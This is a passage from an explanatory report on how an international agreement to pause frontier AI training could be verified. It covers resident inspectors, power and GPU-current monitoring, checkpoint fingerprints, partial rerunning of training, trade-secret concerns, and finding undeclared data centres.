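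A person looking at a rack of servers cannot tell training from other work, so resident inspectors would also need instruments or records. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes using the records that AI companies already keep. Inspectors would work inside the company and could read, but not change, its messages, code, work logs and data on chip use. They could see what the chips did before a pause if the company's systems had recorded it accurately. That is a fair assumption for a company acting alone, but less so if its government is helping it cheat.

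Staffing would be expensive. Placing 30 inspectors at each of 50 data centres would require 1,500, about 15 times as many as the OPCW has. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that inspectors at the OPCW and IAEA earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Many of the people best able to recognise a disguised training run would have to take a large pay cut to become inspectors.

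### Measuring a whole site's power

If a power meter ran continuously, the operator would have to hide the run for all 90 days instead of just during visits.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tests this idea on simulated data centres. The simulated chips' power use drops by roughly 30% about once a second, when they exchange results. The detection method tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of five-minute stretches of it and gave false alarms in 1% of stretches without a large run.

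Operators may try to disguise a run. Of eight kinds of disguise in the study, only one hid more than about a quarter of the five-minute stretches. The researchers then simulated a full day of training for 200 runs with each of two versions of that disguise:

| Runs detected within | 1 hour | 6 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Second version | 44% | 75% | 87% |

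With the first version, the method found 95% of the runs within three hours. With the second, it missed 13% over the whole day, and it would probably have missed most of those however long the meter ran.

Both versions make training less efficient. In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter model on one A100 GPU, the first needed 267% more computation to reach the same result, and the second needed 93% more. For the earlier example of a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, 93% more computation would cost about $1 billion at rental prices or take almost three more months. Pausing for one long inspection costs $54 million. The penalty could be quite different for a frontier model, but even a tenth of the 93% increase would cost more than a pause.

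The main weakness is that nobody has tried the method on a real data centre. The simulation of training draws on published measurements, but the researchers had to build the simulation of serving users themselves and have not checked it against real data. The method also searches only for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Meta's training steps with 100,000 GPUs take about 20 seconds, so the search would have to cover longer cycles unless there is a faster rhythm within each step. The researchers say it can, but each measurement would take longer.

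Other work with a regular rhythm can also set off the alarm, including some ways of running finished models on large batches of text, so an alarm does not prove that a site is training a model. The study allows one false alarm per 1,000 honest sites. A verifier who started a new test every day at 100 honest sites should therefore expect about 37 false alarms a year, even if real sites behave like the simulated ones.

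### Measuring a single chip

Measurements closer to the chips are faster. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a sensor clamped to the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 NVL GPU. The monitor compares the sensor's readings with recordings of the work the operator has declared, such as generating text or sitting idle, and raises an alarm when the current looks different, rather than looking for training specifically.

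Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. All the AI work used a model with 168 million parameters. On the test day, 188 periods of training, lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, were hidden among ordinary text generation, and the monitor detected all of them. The median delay was 3 seconds, not counting periods that began while an earlier alarm was still on. An operator cannot avoid detection by stopping quickly, since one of Meta's training steps takes almost seven times as long as that delay.

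The monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But at that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips with one monitor each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once. This estimate is weak because it rests on a single alarm, but it shows how far the experiment is from a frontier cluster.

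An alarm means only that the chip is doing undeclared work. The monitor raised alarms almost constantly during harmless calculations that had nothing to do with AI. The monitor also depends on good reference recordings. Leaving some of the permitted work out of them is an obvious mistake, because it usually causes constant alarms. But if the recordings contain training, the monitor can stop detecting training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recordings being made, spread them over several days, and test the monitor with known training.

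Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring of the world's AI chips might require millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. With 72 chips to a rack, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 1,400 sensors.

Instruments can also record the data that passes through a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting this data as raw evidence of what the chips did, which the verifier would compare with the operator's declarations. Cameras can show whether anybody moves the chips or tampers with the instruments. The IAEA already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 other sensors in facilities around the world.

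### Keeping checkpoints and logs

An agreement could require operators to keep regular checkpoints and activity logs for a fixed period. For a model with 2 trillion parameters trained with Adam, one checkpoint a day for 90 days would take up about 2.5 petabytes. This is a modest burden for a large operator, and ByteDance already keeps all its old checkpoints.

To make later changes detectable, the operator could give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each file as soon as the file is written. The fingerprint is a short code that does not reveal the file's contents but would come out differently if anyone altered them. After a pause, inspectors could compare the files with fingerprints the operator handed over weeks earlier.

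The fingerprints show that the files have not changed, but not that they were true originally. An operator with a secret run would not submit its checkpoints. The duty therefore works best alongside full declarations of what the chips were used for. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. If the declared work needs only 150 million, the operator has to explain the remaining 66 million. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing such declarations with sensor readings, because hidden work can make the declared work look slower than expected or make the chips use more power than expected.

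### Preserving the machines' state

A second duty could begin when the operator is notified of an inspection. The operator would have to save the state of every job, record what each machine was running, and delete nothing until the inspectors had finished. Fast checkpoints help the inspectors because an operator who can save a run in six minutes has no good excuse for failing to preserve it.

The duty should cover the state of each job rather than the entire contents of memory. The 16,000 GPUs in the earlier example have 1,280 TB of memory in total, which would take 3.6 hours to copy at 100 GB/s. Most of that memory holds duplicates and temporary results.

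If the operator complies, the inspectors find the checkpoint and can ask which run it belongs to, even though the chips have stopped. A dishonest operator could delete the evidence first, because nobody is there to stop it. But if a power meter shows a pattern typical of training up to the hour of the notice, and the preserved files contain no training job, the operator has to explain the difference. An agreement can also make failure to preserve the files a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest for refusing to cooperate, so that inspectors would not have to prove that the missing run existed.

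### Repeating parts of a declared run

Saved checkpoints also let inspectors check a run after it has ended. They load one checkpoint, repeat the next few training steps on the same data, and see whether they arrive at the next saved state. This works just as well after a pause.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested a version of this. The developer submits fingerprints of its checkpoints during training, and the verifier later chooses random segments to repeat. The developer cannot know in advance which ones. If a share *s* of the segments is fake and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one fake is at least

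1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

If 10% of a run is fake, checking 44 segments gives a 99% chance of detecting it. If each segment consists of ten 20-second steps, rerunning all 44 takes about two and a half hours on a cluster as large as the original. With only enough GPUs for one of Meta's 12 replicas, it takes a little over a day. Either way, the verifier needs thousands of GPUs.

The evidence comes from models of only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources needed to train the model again, mostly because the verifier also trained a comparison model. That would be impractical for a frontier model, but repeating the chosen segments provided most of the ability to detect fakes and took less than 1.5 seconds per run. Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which cheaters produced convincing records with fewer resources than honest training requires,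 so the method needs further safeguards.

Other researchers are trying to reduce the storage needed to keep the records and the work needed to check them. The method in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) saves the state of training at intervals, because saving the intermediate results of every step would take too much storage. *Training Witnesses* (2026) aims for a record that can be checked with much less work than repeating the whole run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that partial repetition was one to five years away.

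Rerunning segments of a declared training run can show that it happened as described, for example that it used the permitted code and data, but cannot rule out a second, undeclared run on the same chips.

### Secrets, sabotage and hidden sites

Companies will object that inspectors could learn their trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that rival governments can already steal most of them, because staff change jobs and AI companies are vulnerable to spies and hackers. This may persuade a government that it has little to lose, but it is less likely to persuade a company, which would be giving up complete and current information instead of whatever a thief managed to get.

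Repeating parts of a run need not expose as much. Baker and colleagues suggest doing it in a small data centre that both sides guard. The verifier would provide the computers, while the operator would control what information leaves the building. The inspectors might then learn whether the results match without taking the model away. As a simpler safeguard, MIRI's draft bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training site.

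The instruments themselves could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues recommend using simple designs that both sides have examined, keeping the devices off the internet, and taking some apart to check them. These precautions would slow installation. The MIRI draft would allow more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at military and intelligence sites. This makes the agreement easier to accept but harder to verify at the most sensitive sites.

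Undeclared sites are the most serious gap, because nobody has installed a meter there or submitted any fingerprints. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for AI agreements. Six include satellite surveillance to find hidden sites, five include monitoring of power consumption, and five include protection for whistleblowers. Choussat and Khoja would also compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips each country declares.

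Larger data centres are easier to find. MIRI's draft describes those with more than 100,000 H100s as hard to hide and says intelligence services can probably find those with about 10,000. It predicts that finding sites with fewer than 100 chips would be quite difficult. A conventional frontier run is therefore much easier to find than one spread over many small sites.

Once inspectors suspect a site, stopping a run quickly does not help the operator much. Under the MIRI draft, a large undeclared cluster is a violation whether or not it is training anything, and the operator cannot remove 100,000 chips in six minutes.

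### What visits still add

Visits remain a good way to count chips, even with long notice. Under the MIRI draft, each country would keep a register of its large clusters, with serial numbers where available, update it every 90 days, and need approval to move any chips. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 2% of the listed chips were missing, a sample of 228 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

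Visits are also needed to keep the instruments trustworthy, because someone has to examine the seals, test the meters and check that no power cable bypasses them. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms and pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centres. Between visits, inspectors could use live video to check that chips are still in place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes this as cheaper but less reliable than going in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

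Finally, inspectors can talk to staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly gives inspectors this right. AI inspectors could ask engineers what the cluster was running last month and compare the answers with the logs and meter readings. Baker and colleagues count 529 named contributors to Llama 3, but warn that such numbers may fall as AI takes over more of the work, which would make interviews less useful.
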